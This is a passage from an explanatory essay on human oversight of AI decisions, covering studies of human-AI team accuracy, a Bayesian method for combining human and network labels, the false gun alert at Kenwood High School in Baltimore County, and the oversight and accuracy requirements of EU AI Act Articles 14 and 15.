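AI advice helped people on average, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The last row matters most for the substitution argument, because the case for replacing people is strongest when the machine is more accurate than they are. In those cases, adding a human reviewer tended to make the results worse than the machine's alone.

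Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study, in which the AI was equally accurate and the instructions were the same:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The gain on birds was possible because people and the AI got different pictures wrong. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 5% of the pictures, and someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 95%. The participants came close to that. On hotel reviews, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 88%, but the participants scored lower than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine. Two tasks can't prove this, but it fits the pooled results.

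Reviewers can accept a machine's answers without looking for further information (over-reliance) or ignore answers that deserve attention (under-reliance). Rare events encourage under-reliance. A reviewer who cancelled every alert from the weapon detector without looking would be right more than 99% of the time, but would miss all the weapons. If a detector were nearly always right, reviewers would instead learn to approve everything.

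In the pooled experiments, neither showing reviewers how confident the machine was nor explaining its answer made a significant difference on average.

The experiments varied greatly, though, and they date from January 2020 to June 2023, before the current generation of models. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeats the analysis using a program that keeps adding new studies. It finds a larger loss compared with the better partner alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18), so the pattern has not faded as models have improved. The update is useful, but it is also an example of the practice it examines, because AI agents search for, select and read the studies with minimal human involvement.

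### Combining answers without a reviewer

People's and machines' labels can be combined without either reviewing the other's. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had people and convolutional networks classify the same 4,800 ImageNet pictures with varying amounts of added noise. The people named what they saw and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, without seeing the networks' answers. A statistical model then combined the people's answers with the networks'.

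A simplified case with two possible answers shows how the combination works. A person calls a noisy picture a dog with low confidence, and past pictures show that people are right 60% of the time when they say this. The network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, and its probabilities are well calibrated. If cats and dogs are equally common and the two sources err independently, the odds of cat against dog are

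(0.4 × 0.8) : (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 : 0.12,

so the combined answer is "cat", with a probability of 73%. If the person had been highly confident and people were right 95% of the time at that level, the odds would have been 0.04 to 0.19, and the answer would have been "dog", with a probability of 83%.

The errors of people and networks are not fully independent, so Steyvers and colleagues' model also estimates how strongly their judgements are correlated. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, and about 0.7 between two people or two networks. A second judgement adds more information when the correlation is lower, so the low error consistency between people and networks has a practical benefit. Pairs of one person and one network were often more accurate than two people or two networks. However, a person paired with AlexNet did not always do better than two people, because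 AlexNet made so many mistakes that they outweighed the benefit of the lower correlation.

This method avoids over-reliance because the person answers before seeing the machine's answer. But it needs pictures with known answers to estimate how reliable each confidence rating is, and an official deciding a single unusual case may have no such pictures. The networks in the experiment are also old. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models by turning a measure of their uncertainty into probabilities.

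When the machine is much better than the person, even an ideal combination of their answers gains little from the person's. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people could then get better results by always following the AI's advice, and asks why, apart from legal and ethical reasons, anyone should be involved at all. For a task like reading clear number plates, there may be no good answer, because an official who re-reads the same photograph adds little if the program reads it better.

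In most official decisions, another reason to keep a person involved is that they can gather evidence beyond the photograph, which these experiments mostly don't test. Roseville's officers find the car, read its plate from close up and ask another agency about its status. The benefit comes more from this evidence than from having a human collect it. Some of the checks could in principle be automated, but someone has to be responsible for making them before the police draw their guns.

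### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil, was sitting with his teammates outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. He had been holding a packet of crisps, and the AI system Omnilert flagged him as possibly carrying a gun. Police arrived, pointed guns at him and told him to get on the ground. Allen said they came in about eight cars, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

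The human review had worked. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Safety staff and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
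| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

Under the school system's procedure, only its safety department decides whether to call the police, and principals receive the alerts for information. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture of Allen's hand. The inspector general found that someone doing this on a phone could easily overlook the text message that cancelled the alert. The principal tried to contact the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after the police said they had cleared the school grounds.

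The principal looked at the video and still thought the alert worth reporting, so over-reliance is too simple an explanation. Perhaps the word "gun" influenced what the principal saw in a blurred image, but the published account can't show that. Communication certainly failed, because fifteen people received the alert and one of them acted on it even though the reviewers had correctly cancelled it. Sending an alert to more people increases the chance that someone will miss a cancellation.

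The accounts also differ on why the program raised the alert. A company spokesperson said that the lighting and other problems with the image made the packet look like a gun. The inspector general concluded that the program had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the packet. Outsiders can't easily settle such a question about a neural network, even when they can see the image.

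Allen is Black, and his family suspects that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, on the grounds that the program does not take a person's race or gender into account. But a program that doesn't use race can still raise more false alarms about some groups than others, just as age-estimation programs make larger errors for some groups. Investigators would have to compare false-alarm rates across groups to find out whether this one does. Allen's grandfather pointed out that the question of bias also applies to the people who responded to the alert.

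### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, which the Act calls automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

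Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. In the instructions for use, developers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. They must also guard against attacks, including adversarial examples. The article sets no minimum accuracy, and it doesn't require developers to report precision at the rate at which the event really occurs. A developer might therefore state the weapon detector's 99.9% accuracy and leave the buyer to work out what share of its alarms would be false.

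Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as emotion recognition where it is still legal, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The Act's list does not name number-plate readers or gun detectors, and the Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

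Article 14 requires that overseers understand the system and have the power to overrule it, which fits the experiments on human review better than simply requiring a human in the loop would. It can't make overseers good at deciding when to use that power. At Kenwood High School, which EU law does not cover, the reviewers had the power to overrule the system and used it correctly within two minutes. A less prominent requirement in the article, that oversight include suitable tools for showing people what the system is doing, is the most relevant to that evening. A cancellation that replaced the alert on the principal's screen might have kept the police away.
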